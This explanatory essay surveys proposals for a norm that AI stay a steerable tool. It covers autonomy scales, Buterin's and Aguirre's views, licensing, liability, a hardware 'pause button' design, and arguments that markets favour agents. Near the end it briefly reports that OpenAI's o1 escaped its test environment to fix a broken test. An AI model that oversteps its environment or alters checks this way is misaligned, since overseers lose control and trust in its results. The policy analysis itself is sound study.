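# Keeping AI a tool without a central ban: liability, insurance, standards, professional norms and developer abstention

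## What is a norm against autonomous AI agents?

A norm against autonomous AI agents, or "tool-only norm" for short, is a shared expectation among the people and companies that make AI that they will build systems people steer and will not build systems that pursue goals unattended. Tool AI does bounded work on request, and a person decides each consequential step. An autonomous agent gets a goal, plans how to reach it and takes consequential actions without a person approving each one.

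Chatbots and agents usually run on the same component, a large language model, which is a program that has learned to continue text from enormous amounts of it. A plain chatbot shows its answer to the reader and stops. To make an agent, developers add software that lets the model browse websites, edit files, run commands and send messages, and that feeds the results back into the model until the task ends. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 commercial agents, that a chatbot mostly does harm when somebody acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website.

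Some supporters of the norm fear misalignment, the possibility that a capable system will pursue something other than what people want from it. A person who decides each step has a chance to refuse a bad one. But a norm is weaker than a law because breaking it carries no criminal penalty. People would need other reasons to follow it, such as professional reputation, the terms of an insurance policy or the fear of a lawsuit, and it is unclear whether any of these would be enough without an authority that can forbid agents outright.

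### From tool to agent

Tool and agent are the ends of a scale. Engineers have graded automation this way for decades, with a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and later with the levels of driving automation that the car industry uses (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). For AI agents, the TrustX framework adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades a system by the role it leaves to its user.

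| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the system helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and system share the planning and the work; the user can edit the plan or take over a task |
| L3 | Consultant | The system plans and leads; the user gives feedback and preferences but cannot take over |
| L4 | Approver | The system works alone and stops only when something blocks it or when a consequential action needs a signature |
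| L5 | Observer | The system makes every decision; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its software tools, the computer and the request are the same at every level. At L1 the user does the research, and the system suggests search terms and summarises the reports that the user opens. At L2 the system drafts a plan, the user rewrites it, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading. By L4 the system chooses its own datasets and interrupts the user only for a password or to confirm the format of the report, and at L5 it delivers a finished report.

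Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability, since the system's ability doesn't change from one level to the next. If they are right, a company could follow the tool-only norm and still sell its strongest model, as long as it limited the model's autonomy. If autonomy simply increased with capability, the norm would in effect require weaker AI. The claim looks sound for a single product with fixed software around it. It is less secure for the model inside, because the same model that answers questions in a chat window can also run an unattended agent once somebody writes the surrounding program.

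They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, meaning the capacity to act, which depends largely on the tools a system can use. A program that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision and endanger nobody. A norm based on autonomy alone would therefore cover a lot of harmless automation, which is why the definition of an agent needs the word "consequential".

On this scale, a translation program is at L1, or arguably below the scale, because the user pastes in a text, reads the result and decides what to do with it. A coding assistant that asks before each change is at about L2, as long as the programmer reads the proposed changes, corrects them and writes some of the code. An unattended coding agent that takes a bug report in the evening and produces a tested fix by morning is at L4 if it stops to ask for passwords and for approval of risky commands, and at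 L5 if the programmer can only watch it or switch it off.

L1 and L2 fall on the tool side of the norm and L5 falls on the agent side. The levels in between are harder to classify. An L4 system is meant to stop for a person's approval before consequential steps, but somebody has to program it to recognise those steps, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard to do reliably. They also worry about users who approve everything without reading it. A programmer who does this has turned the careful L2 assistant into something close to an L5 agent without changing its settings. When an L4 system needs only one click before it can, say, earn money on its own, they regard its risks as similar to those of an L5 system.

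Real products also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues, who relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and ran no tests of their own, placed chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents, which click and type on websites, at L4 to L5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent alone spans L2 to L4. Agents for business workflows are low on the scale while an employee sets them up, but often run at L3 to L5 once an incoming email or a database change can start them with nobody present. A norm would therefore have to apply to modes and settings, because one that sorted products by name would miss most of these differences.

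Scales of agent autonomy differ in what they count as the highest level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing definitions, includes a scale whose highest level is a system able to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that no such agent is yet in operation. On the user-centred scale, agents at the highest level, L5, are already on sale. A ban on "full autonomy" could therefore cover no existing system or a sizeable share of the office software market, depending on which definition its supporters adopt.

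### Three versions of the norm

The slogan version of this norm comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its pace, and that pursuing profit alone will not lead to the right direction. This became defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power, without relying on central authorities. For AI, the essay recommends tools that enhance human thinking instead of replacing it. For example, most image generators take one instruction from a person and do the rest, whereas an AI version of Photoshop would let the artist and the AI improve a draft together in real time. The essay argues that human feedback at each step of a decision gives people less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, and so lowers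 the chance that it does something badly at odds with human values.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, compressed this into the phrase "AI-as-tools rather than AI-as-highly-autonomous-agents". The phrase describes what to build today, as the first stage of a path that continues through brain-computer interfaces to a superintelligence that tightly joins humans and machines. Buterin does not expect tools directed by people to compete forever with machines that think a thousand times faster than people. He does not say how autonomous "highly autonomous" is, but his version of the norm discourages moves toward greater autonomy, and an unattended coding agent is plainly such a move. He still held this view in February 2026, when he rebuked a developer who had described an AI agent he had built. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his objection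 to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws a more definite line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of scope; and intelligence, or competence at mental tasks. He would forbid, for now, systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. Systems that lack at least one of them can count as tools. His examples of the safest kind are strong in only one property. An auction bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, was highly competent at a single task.

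Systems with two of the properties stay lawful under this scheme, but Aguirre expects them to need a good deal of management and notes that a tool can still be as dangerous as a chainsaw. He wants people at the centre of what a system does. Where it acts alone, he wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He also acknowledges that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is in tension with the idea that developers can freely choose whether a system is autonomous.

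The narrowest claim belongs to four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object only to systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They accept semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Their own ladder has five rungs, and it sorts systems by how much of the program the model controls:

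- A simple processor, whose output has no effect on what the program does next.
- A router, which picks between paths that a developer has written.
- A tool-caller, which chooses a function and the inputs to it.
- A multi-step agent, which also decides whether to carry on.
- A fully autonomous agent, which writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with the control a user cedes. This is clearest for security. At the first four levels of autonomy, the developer has written all the code the agent can use, and so can block dangerous actions in advance, such as sending messages to third parties. An agent that writes its own code can take actions the developer never anticipated. Errors also compound, because an agent bases later actions on a wrong fact that a chatbot would only have stated in an answer. Trust increases these risks, since people give a system that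 usually works access to more of their data and accounts. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking one system against another.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news, grouped them under fourteen values such as privacy and accuracy, and judged how each fares as autonomy grows. Their argument is orderly, but it doesn't measure harm. They also found that greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks for five of the fourteen values, including assistance and efficiency. Rising risk alone therefore doesn't establish that nobody should build fully autonomous agents; that conclusion also depends on their finding that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Feng and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic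 about L5 either, suggest two exceptions: some information may be so complex that a person who intervenes only adds mistakes, and an agent in a sealed test environment may be unable to hurt anyone outside it.

The definition of full autonomy is ambiguous. If "beyond predefined constraints" is taken literally, a coding agent that runs inside a locked-down virtual machine is not fully autonomous, and the norm forbids relatively little. But the fifth level of the scale mentions only a model that creates and executes new code, which coding agents do routinely, including those that ask the programmer before every command. The same product can be L2 when classified by the user's role and at the top level when classified by its control of the program.

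The three versions give different answers in ordinary cases. A self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions that no one approves, but Aguirre would leave it to existing regulation because it is narrow, and it does not write its own code. The unattended coding agent violates the slogan. Whether it crosses Aguirre's line depends on how general and capable its model is, and the best models of late 2026 are much closer to that line than those of March 2025, when he drew it.

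### What would back the norm up

The proposals differ even more over enforcement, and explaining how requires a few legal terms. Most AI systems involve three parties: the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, who offers it as a service; and the user, who puts it to work. One company can fill two roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. The roles can also blur. HubSpot, a maker of business software, sells an agent builder that runs on OpenAI's models, and its customers decide what their agents do and whether they need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of whom can fully see or control what the other contributes.

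If such an agent wipes a clinic's appointment records, then under negligence law the clinic can recover its losses from a company only if the company's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, the clinic can recover if the company's product or activity caused the harm, however careful the company was. Both rules work mainly by making people pay after the harm, and they influence conduct beforehand only to the extent that people expect to pay. Licensing, by contrast, makes the activity unlawful until an authority permits it, and the authority can refuse or withdraw permission.

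Aguirre wants nearly all of this machinery. His proposal has four parts:

1. Developers would report the computing power that goes into training and running any model above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.)
2. The law would cap that computing power, at first at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second. When he wrote, the cap on the total was higher than any existing model had needed.
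3. Those who create or operate systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, "joint and several", which means that every responsible company is answerable and they must settle the shares among themselves. Developers could escape to a milder rule by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
4. A regulator would issue licences in tiers, from simple notification for modest systems up to safety guarantees before development for the most capable.

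A cap on computing power applies equally to a passive question-answerer and an agent of the same size. Aguirre intends it as a backstop against superintelligence, enforced partly by security features on the chips and backed by an agreement between at least the United States and China. He admits that cheaper hardware and better algorithms will make it less effective over time. The liability rule and the licences do take autonomy into account. Liability would apply first, because legislatures are slow and courts already exist, but he writes that it is ultimately not the right mechanism for large-scale risks to the public, and that AI will need a regulator as aviation and medicines do.

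Buterin would prefer to rely on liability alone, because he distrusts any central body with the power to decide who may build AI. He would hold users liable first, since they decide how a system acts in the world, and then deployers and developers as well, since many users could never pay for a catastrophe. Only if liability proved too weak would he turn to hardware controls, and then to the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He also distrusts concentrated control by companies, and argued in an essay that safety should not depend on a single laboratory with a decisive lead (*Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, EconoTimes, 5 December 2026).

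In their conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues ask for wide adoption of clear autonomy levels, reliable ways to override an agent, and methods of checking that it stays within its limits. They name no statute, penalty or regulator there. They mention policy as well as engineering, but they appeal mainly to the people who build agents. Of the three norms, this one relies most on voluntary compliance and offers the least recourse if a developer refuses.

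### A norm against products already on sale

In early 2025, when these last three proposals appeared, a developer could still have declined to enter the market for agents. By late 2026, agents had become ordinary commercial products. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and several universities, found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who are not software developers. More than a tenth of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. In August 2026, the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* that Codex had 20 million weekly users.

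These figures count users and requests, not how many people let the agent run unattended or how many read every change. Still, someone who runs three agents at once, or assigns a day's work in one request, is unlikely to be approving each step. Paying customers have already formed the habit that the norm would discourage, and the companies have strong commercial reasons to encourage it.

A tool-only norm would therefore have to reverse an existing practice or limit it. Taken literally, the slogan would require a reversal, and companies would have to withdraw their unattended modes or rebuild them around human decisions. Drawing the line where autonomy, generality and intelligence combine would limit the practice instead. Most current products could stay on sale as long as their makers stopped short of that line, which is a lot to ask of companies whose declared aim is to build AGI. The Hugging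 Face version, read loosely, is the mildest, since a company could keep selling coding agents to millions of people as long as the code stayed contained.

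## Why does defensive accelerationism oppose central licensing?

In September 2023 two American senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most capable AI models. Under the outline from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, an independent oversight body would register companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to file information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its power to enforce. The body's staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried that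 the industry would capture its regulator. Victims could also sue, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.

The outline does not distinguish tools from agents. A very capable chatbot would need a licence, while an unattended program running on a weak model might not. But the oversight body could easily add autonomy to its conditions and refuse a licence to any developer that sells unattended agents. That would be the most direct way to enforce a tool-only norm. Buterin wants much the same outcome but rejects this method. He gave his reasons in essays in 2023 and 2025, and some are much stronger than others.

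### The centre as a source of risk

Buterin's most general reason, as he put it in 2025, is that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His evidence comes from Covid. Several governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and this research may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. Compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that he thinks may last for decades.

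These examples support his case less than he suggests. The first is a conjecture, as he acknowledges by writing "may", and if true it could equally support a stricter licensor that could forbid governments as well as companies from running dangerous experiments. The WHO's mistake is better evidence. When many countries rely on one body's view, they all make its errors at the same time, and a single AI licensor could misjudge a danger in the same way.

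Buterin's 2023 argument is more specific to AI. Distance and limited attention used to constrain rulers, and he fears that AI removes the limit on attention. OpenAI was then serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and similar methods might let a political elite of 500 people control a whole country. With a robot army, there would also be no soldiers to refuse an order. Because licensing would reserve the strongest systems for a few, he thinks it could raise the risk of a permanent tyranny even if it lowered the risk of extinction.

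Whether licensing would concentrate the industry depends on the licence. The programmes that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted would probably burden small companies more than large ones, since much of the cost of testing and paperwork does not fall with the firm's size. But a handful of companies already dominate frontier AI without a licence to protect them, and Buterin himself observes that many markets turn out to be natural monopolies. Licensing might therefore worsen the concentration that already exists, but rejecting it would not be enough to end that concentration.

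Buterin's other example of bad central control was the OpenAI board's attempt to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the month he was writing. In his view, five unaccountable people acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees threatened to leave en masse. He called the structure an abject failure. But no regulator was involved. The board was a company's own voluntary safeguard, and a norm without legal force would have to rely on safeguards of that kind. An American public agency at least has to give reasons that a court can review. The episode is an argument against opaque power in general, and it counts against private self-restraint at least as much as against licensing.

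Buterin also polled his followers on social media, asking whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by one group with a ten-year head start. He reports that a majority chose delay in all nine versions of the question, whether the monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, and that delay won by at least two to one in seven of them. He took this to explain the popular resistance to licensing. The polls were small and the respondents selected themselves. More importantly, the polls asked about a monopoly, whereas the Blumenthal-Hawley scheme would have admitted any company that met its conditions. A proper survey found a similar preference for delay, though it did not ask about licensing either. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites this October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the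 research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

Buterin's polls led him to wonder whether people might prefer a ban on research into extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for medicine, combined with compulsory open source for everything still allowed. A ban is also a form of central control, so his objection to licensing may be that someone has to choose which developers can build AI, whereas a ban applies to everyone. Most of his later proposals make more sense on this reading.

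### Rules that go out of date

The leading American proposal of 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt by further training). Developers would have had to test these models for safety before release, and would have been liable if they took too little care. Many critics called the bill a threat to open source, but Buterin disagreed because the thresholds were so high that even Llama 3, Meta's downloadable model, probably fell below them.

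He complained that the bill "overfitted", a statistical term for matching past data so closely that a model fails on new data. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a model near the state of the art for $6 million, by his figure, about a seventeenth of the threshold. OpenAI's o1 did more of its computing while answering questions, which moved part of the cost from training to use. A rule based on training cost would have missed both developments within months.

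He was right about the threshold, and the GPT-4 example in the senators' outline has become outdated in the same way. Much cheaper models now outperform GPT-4, so a licensor that took the example literally would have to license a large part of the industry. But SB 1047 did not require a licence. It combined testing duties with liability, the remedy Buterin himself favours. Fixed thresholds are therefore a flaw in any kind of rule that uses them, including Aguirre's caps on computing power.

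The usual remedy is to let an agency revise the thresholds as the technology changes. Wide discretion would let the agency keep up but give it the kind of power that Buterin distrusts, while precise rules would limit that power but go out of date. Liability avoids some of this problem because a court considers what harm occurred and who caused it, regardless of what the model cost. A tool-only norm might also last longer than SB 1047 would have, because it concerns who decides each consequential step, which does not depend on the model's cost.

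Buterin also thinks licensors are too cautious. He believes the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone may sell it, is far too ready to delay or block approval, and he points to the slow approval of Covid tests and of vaccines for Covid and malaria. Such delays do serious harm when the product is a vaccine, but they are a weaker objection to licensing autonomous agents, because people who want a tool-only norm already want to delay those agents.

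### Exempt armies and successful cheats

Buterin expects any safety law to exempt the government's military and the companies that work closely with it, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The Blumenthal-Hawley outline does put its duties on companies. But he admits that lawsuits would not reach armies either, so his objection is a reason to expect less from licensing but doesn't strengthen the case for liability.

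Buterin's last argument is that restraint can work for a time and in some places, but not forever. Outside a totalitarian world, he writes, "not advancing is unstable", because whoever cheats most and can plausibly deny it gets ahead. His examples of restraint working are European food, which he considers healthier than American food for this reason, and the success of nuclear non-proliferation so far.

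How much a cheat gains depends on how AI capability grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Buterin explained that if all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. As an illustration, suppose that a system's capability x grows at a rate proportional to its square, dx/dt = kx², because better AI also speeds up the research that improves it. A laboratory that starts 10 per cent ahead is 22 per cent ahead when its rival has doubled in capability, and eleven times as capable when its rival has grown tenfold. Nobody knows whether real progress follows such a curve, but if it does, a small and deniable violation could be decisive. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic discovery that its finder can immediately use to make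 further discoveries before anyone else does.

This is the most damaging of his arguments, but it damages the case for a voluntary norm more than the case for licensing. If restraint is unstable even when the law requires it, it should be less stable when it is voluntary. A licensor can inspect a developer it suspects of cheating and withdraw its permission, while a developer that quietly breaks a norm risks its reputation, and only if somebody finds out.

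Buterin concedes that non-proliferation has worked, but its success doesn't support relying on a norm, because the treaty behind it depends on international inspectors and gives five states a privileged status as nuclear powers. It is evidence that restraint can last for decades with central enforcement and unequal rights, and he dislikes both. His 2023 essay also credits international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol with the recovery of the ozone layer. He uses this example to show that people can steer technology deliberately, but it was governments that did so, through a treaty.

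Buterin does have one example that involves no government. Computers on the Ethereum network can run different versions of its software, and the community tries to keep any one version from controlling more than half of the network. He describes social pressure as playing the role of an antitrust regulator. The share of the leading version, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to below 45. He presents this as a partial success that took deliberate effort, and worries that the balance is inherently unstable. The people involved also had an unusually strong common interest in the network's health, and switching versions did not mean giving up a product that millions of customers pay for.

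Buterin could answer that a tool-only norm requires less restraint than a general slowdown. He complained in 2023 that the AI safety movement mostly told developers to stop, and he offered them a list of profitable things to build instead. A developer who can make good money from tools has less reason to break the norm, but this only helps if tools can compete with agents.

### Short timelines and the soft pause

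The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. He had proposed speeding up defensive technology, such as vaccines and secure software, and they replied that this would be fine if we had fifty years. They expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence about three years after that. They argued that defensive technology could not arrive in time, so someone also had to slow the dangerous work, with regulation strong enough to upset powerful people.

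In January 2025 Buterin admitted that he had offered no specific way to slow anything down, apart from vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He proposed relying on liability first and, if that proved too weak, temporarily cutting the world's computing power, which he calls a "soft pause". He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

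He mentions existing proposals to make owners register AI hardware and verify its location. The more advanced version, as Buterin describes it, would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware. Laptops and other consumer machines do not get one.
2. Once a week, the hardware needs a fresh digital signature from each of three major international bodies. At least one of them must have no military affiliation.
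3. The signatures are the same for every machine in the world, so the three bodies cannot authorise one data centre without authorising all the others.
4. If any of the three withholds its signature, all the hardware stops when the current week's permission runs out.
5. Random inspections check that owners have not removed or bypassed the chip.

Buterin adds that the hardware could require proof that the signatures are public on a blockchain, so that nobody could issue them in secret.

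He argues that the design would do developers little harm until an emergency. He also expects it to keep working as technology changes, because computing power has mattered in every generation of AI so far. Cutting that power to a tenth or a hundredth could decide whether people win a fast-moving struggle with a runaway system. Having to go online every week would annoy people enough that they would resist extending the scheme to their own computers. And because the restriction is built into the hardware and applies equally to every machine, he thinks it would be much harder to exempt an army than under a law that orders people to switch off.

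The claim about robustness is the weakest of these. "Industrial-scale" is a threshold like the one in SB 1047, and it will become outdated. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so he calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps".

Using the button would also be more disruptive now than when he described it. Tens of millions of people work through AI every week, so a stop would interrupt ordinary business everywhere, and the three bodies might hesitate until it was too late. The chip also could not distinguish agents from tools, so a translation service would shut down along with the unattended coding agents. The soft pause could give people more time in a crisis, but it would do nothing to keep AI a tool the rest of the time.

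### Is the pause itself central control?

Three international bodies that can switch off nearly all of the world's AI look a lot like a central authority, so the pause is hard to reconcile with the claim that the centre is a source of risk. Because all three signatures are necessary, each body has a veto over everyone. A government that captured one of them could demand concessions in return for its signature. If hackers or a budget dispute paralysed one, the result would be a pause that nobody had chosen. Somebody must also appoint the three bodies, make the chips and send the inspectors.

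Buterin's plan fits much better with an objection to selecting who may run. The signatories could decide only whether everyone runs or nobody does. They could not favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and they could not attach conditions, which is most of what a licensor does. Buterin contrasts his plan with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits on its hardware. If the world has to limit people, Buterin would limit everyone "on an equal footing".

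Buterin has exchanged a broad power over particular developers for a narrow power over all of them at once. This is probably an improvement if the main fear is favouritism, but it helps less if the main fear is error, since three bodies that consult the same experts can all make the same mistake. The system could also drift toward selective control, because a register of the world's AI hardware, with verified locations and a chip that can stop it, is most of what a government would need. Buterin's safeguard is that the signatures cannot single out a machine, but a later generation of chips could drop that feature.

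### From data centres to "Plan C"

Buterin repeated the idea in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building large AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2025) reports that Buterin said policymakers and engineers should prepare a pause button for use if the risks become acute, instead of slowing AI development now. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he supported distinguishing very large clusters from consumer hardware.

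Three months later, on 25 March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A moratorium leaves existing data centres running and, if only one country adopts it, lets the others continue to build. But a legislature can pass one on its own, whereas the pause button requires special chips in the world's industrial hardware before an emergency, and nobody has begun to install them.

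Buterin does not like the data centres themselves. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), dated the same day as the bill, he describes the industry's vision as cubic kilometres of identical machines that automate everything as fast as possible. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin Calls AGI Race Flawed, Pitches Ethereum-Led AI* reports that a month earlier he had objected to the phrase "work on AGI" because he thinks it turns AI into a contest in which all that matters is who ends up on top.

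That complaint is central to Buterin's longest statement of 2026. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on 28 November, is a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". It is advice to resign at once and explain your concerns to governments and the press, meant for people at frontier AI companies who believe their employer is recklessly building something that could end the world. Alexander opposes this advice because he wants to keep "Plan C" possible. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about safety race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, then release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

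Buterin calls this functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, since both say that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good people, and that we should therefore build it first. He draws on Alexander's earlier distinction between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for either side, and asymmetric ones, such as honest debate, which favour whoever is right. Buterin argues that a lead in AI is symmetric. He also asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule, and he suspects that in an average conflict both sides have good reason to think they are right. He says he holds all of these views with only medium confidence.

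Buterin's practical worry in the essay is close to his old objection to licensing, but it concerns companies rather than a regulator. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argues that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each would treat faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. Even careful laboratories would then race each other, and a small circle of executives, advisers and officials would decide how the world uses advanced AI. As one alternative, he suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, between jurisdictions so that no single organisation had the complete set. Like the soft pause, this relies on several holders, none of whom can act alone.

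Alexander's reply, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, narrows the disagreement. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one, but he rejects one-sided surrender in that case, which he compares to asking Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil. Pace thinks the comparison is wrong and instead compares joining the race to Mexican citizens arming themselves to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, while promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had stopped the cartels would arrest these citizens too.

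The analogies differ over whether a careful laboratory is defending itself or adding to the danger. If the danger comes only from reckless rivals, a laboratory that stops alone surrenders to them. But if a superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, each additional developer in the race increases the danger, and Buterin and Pace have the better argument. Buterin leans toward this second view because he has doubts about whether anyone can align such a system.

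But Buterin's own instability argument supports Alexander. In January 2025 Buterin wrote that those who hold back lose to those who cheat, which is Alexander's reason for not stopping alone. Buterin proposes making a lead less valuable by spreading defensive tools and, according to EconoTimes, giving the public access to model weights. He was less confident in this approach in 2023, when he feared that the strongest AI might improve itself too quickly for anything to restore the balance. A company that gave up autonomous agents on its own would also be betting that a lead can be made less valuable.

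## Why do companies build agents rather than tools?

A company that gives up agents risks losing its place in a race to superintelligence, and it turns away customers who would pay to hand over whole tasks. Liability, insurance or professional disapproval can keep AI a tool only if they outweigh the revenue from those customers. Until 2025 there was little except theory about how much money is at stake and how much of it depends on leaving people out of decisions, but there is now some evidence, nearly all of it about programming.

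### The argument that tools become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain what he meant by a tool. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought that in nearly all software, programmers could separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, and he expected AGI to work as a tool too.

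Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects tools to lose to agents in any competitive market, mainly because people are slow. He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much a process can speed up when one step stays slow. If a person's checks take up a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions.

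Removing human review also gives a larger speedup as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes fifty minutes to write a report and a person takes ten to check it. Dropping the check makes the process 1.2 times as fast. If the AI needs only one minute, dropping the check makes the process eleven times as fast.

Keeping a person involved may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player has help from a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and later chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some of them as trivial as a mouse slip.

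Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because acting lets them gather information. A program that has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range, would need roughly a thousand results from randomly chosen doses. If it can choose each dose, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten tests. In simple problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). His best real example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

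This second argument threatens a tool-only norm less than it seems to. Branwen counts many things as actions, including a network selecting which parts of a sentence to focus on and which examples to train on. A translation program can do both and still leave a person to decide what to do with the translation. The norm applies to consequential actions in the world, so a developer could let a model experiment freely in training and then sell it as a tool.

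The model might not stay docile, though. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If that tendency is general, having a person approve each step matters more for safety but takes no less effort.

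Supporters of a norm against building agents mainly have to answer the argument about delay. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

### Human control as ordinary business

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, and that market forces will be the main cause, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They also think that speed, the clearest advantage of machines, matters in few jobs. In a nuclear reactor, for example, engineers use narrow automation for the responses that must be fast, and people keep control of the plant.

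But Narayanan and Kapoor favour looser control than a tool-only norm would impose. They support audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, circuit breakers that halt it automatically, and actions that people can undo. They consider it extreme to require a person to approve every action. In most settings, they write, either the person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the system loses to a less safe competitor. Branwen would agree with that, but disagrees with them about whether the benefits of looser forms of control outweigh the drawbacks.

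Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that markets reward caution is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, became the market leader. Cruise, which was more aggressive, was set to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its notoriously lax self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these outcomes. However, they attribute much of Cruise's failure to the loss of its licence, so the market that rewarded caution was one in which an authority could withdraw permission to operate.

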